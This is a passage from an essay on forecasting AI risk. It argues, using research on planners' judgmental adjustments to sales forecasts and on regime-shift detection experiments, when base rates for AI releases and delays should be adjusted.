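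Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case when someone justifies a policy by multiplying an extinction estimate by the number of lives at stake. With eight billion people, a 1 percent risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01 percent risk means 800,000, and the available evidence doesn't firmly distinguish these risks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, and the same reasoning supports using base rates for common events like delays.

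### How often do adjustments help?

Anyone who dislikes a base rate can dismiss it by claiming that people will adapt. A critic of AI companies can dismiss a record of few accidents by saying that attackers will adapt, and an executive can dismiss a record of many by saying that the company has learned. Either may be right, but they need to say who will do what, and by when, to give a reason for setting the record aside.

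The best evidence on such adjustments comes from companies that forecast sales. A computer projects past sales forward, and a planner changes the result if, for example, a big customer is about to leave. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that staff at four large companies changed 75 percent of the computer's forecasts, and staff at one of them changed 91 percent.

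In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments to computer-based forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Using the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) report in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* that planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors. For instance, a planner might change a forecast because the last one had been far off.

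In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), an earlier study of about 60,000 forecasts, large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it, which suggests that they were too optimistic. According to figures from this research quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Judgment Can Add Accuracy*, adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points at every company except a retailer, where upward changes raised it from 32 to 65 percent. The retailer's result may exaggerate the mistake, since a shop that would rather overstock than run out has a reason to forecast high.

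This evidence only partly applies to AI. A computer's sales forecast is based on years of regular data, so it is harder to improve on than a rate based on 40 releases. But planners improved the forecasts only about half the time, even though they find out every month whether they were right, and forecasters of AI risk get much less practice.

OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends changing a statistical forecast only for important information that the model lacks, and writing down each reason. OpenAI's announcement that a model had reached the Critical level would qualify, because none of the earlier releases happened under that condition, but a sense that the industry has become more serious would not. The research also gives little support to small corrections, such as raising a 5 percent rate to 6.

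People make predictable mistakes when they judge whether underlying conditions have changed. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) describes experiments in which a computer drew colored balls from a mostly red bin and might switch at any time to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. If the red bin is 60 percent red, the blue bin is 60 percent blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 2 percent, a blue ball on the first draw raises that probability only to 3 percent. If the bins are 90 percent red and 90 percent blue, and the chance of a switch is 10 percent, the same draw raises it to 50 percent.

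Participants paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these conditions. They overreacted when the bins were similar and switches were rare, and underreacted when the bins were very different and switches were common. Sales planners who keep adjusting forecasts of steady products may be making the first mistake. The AI forecasts that Todd scored look more like the second mistake, because most forecasters were slow to accept a faster trend in a field where conditions change often.

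The quality of the signal matters as well as how often things change. A developer that holds back a finished model loses money, so the delay is a fairly clear sign of how it now behaves. A chief executive's call for caution while training continues is almost as likely if the company is behaving as it did before, so a forecaster should barely adjust for it.
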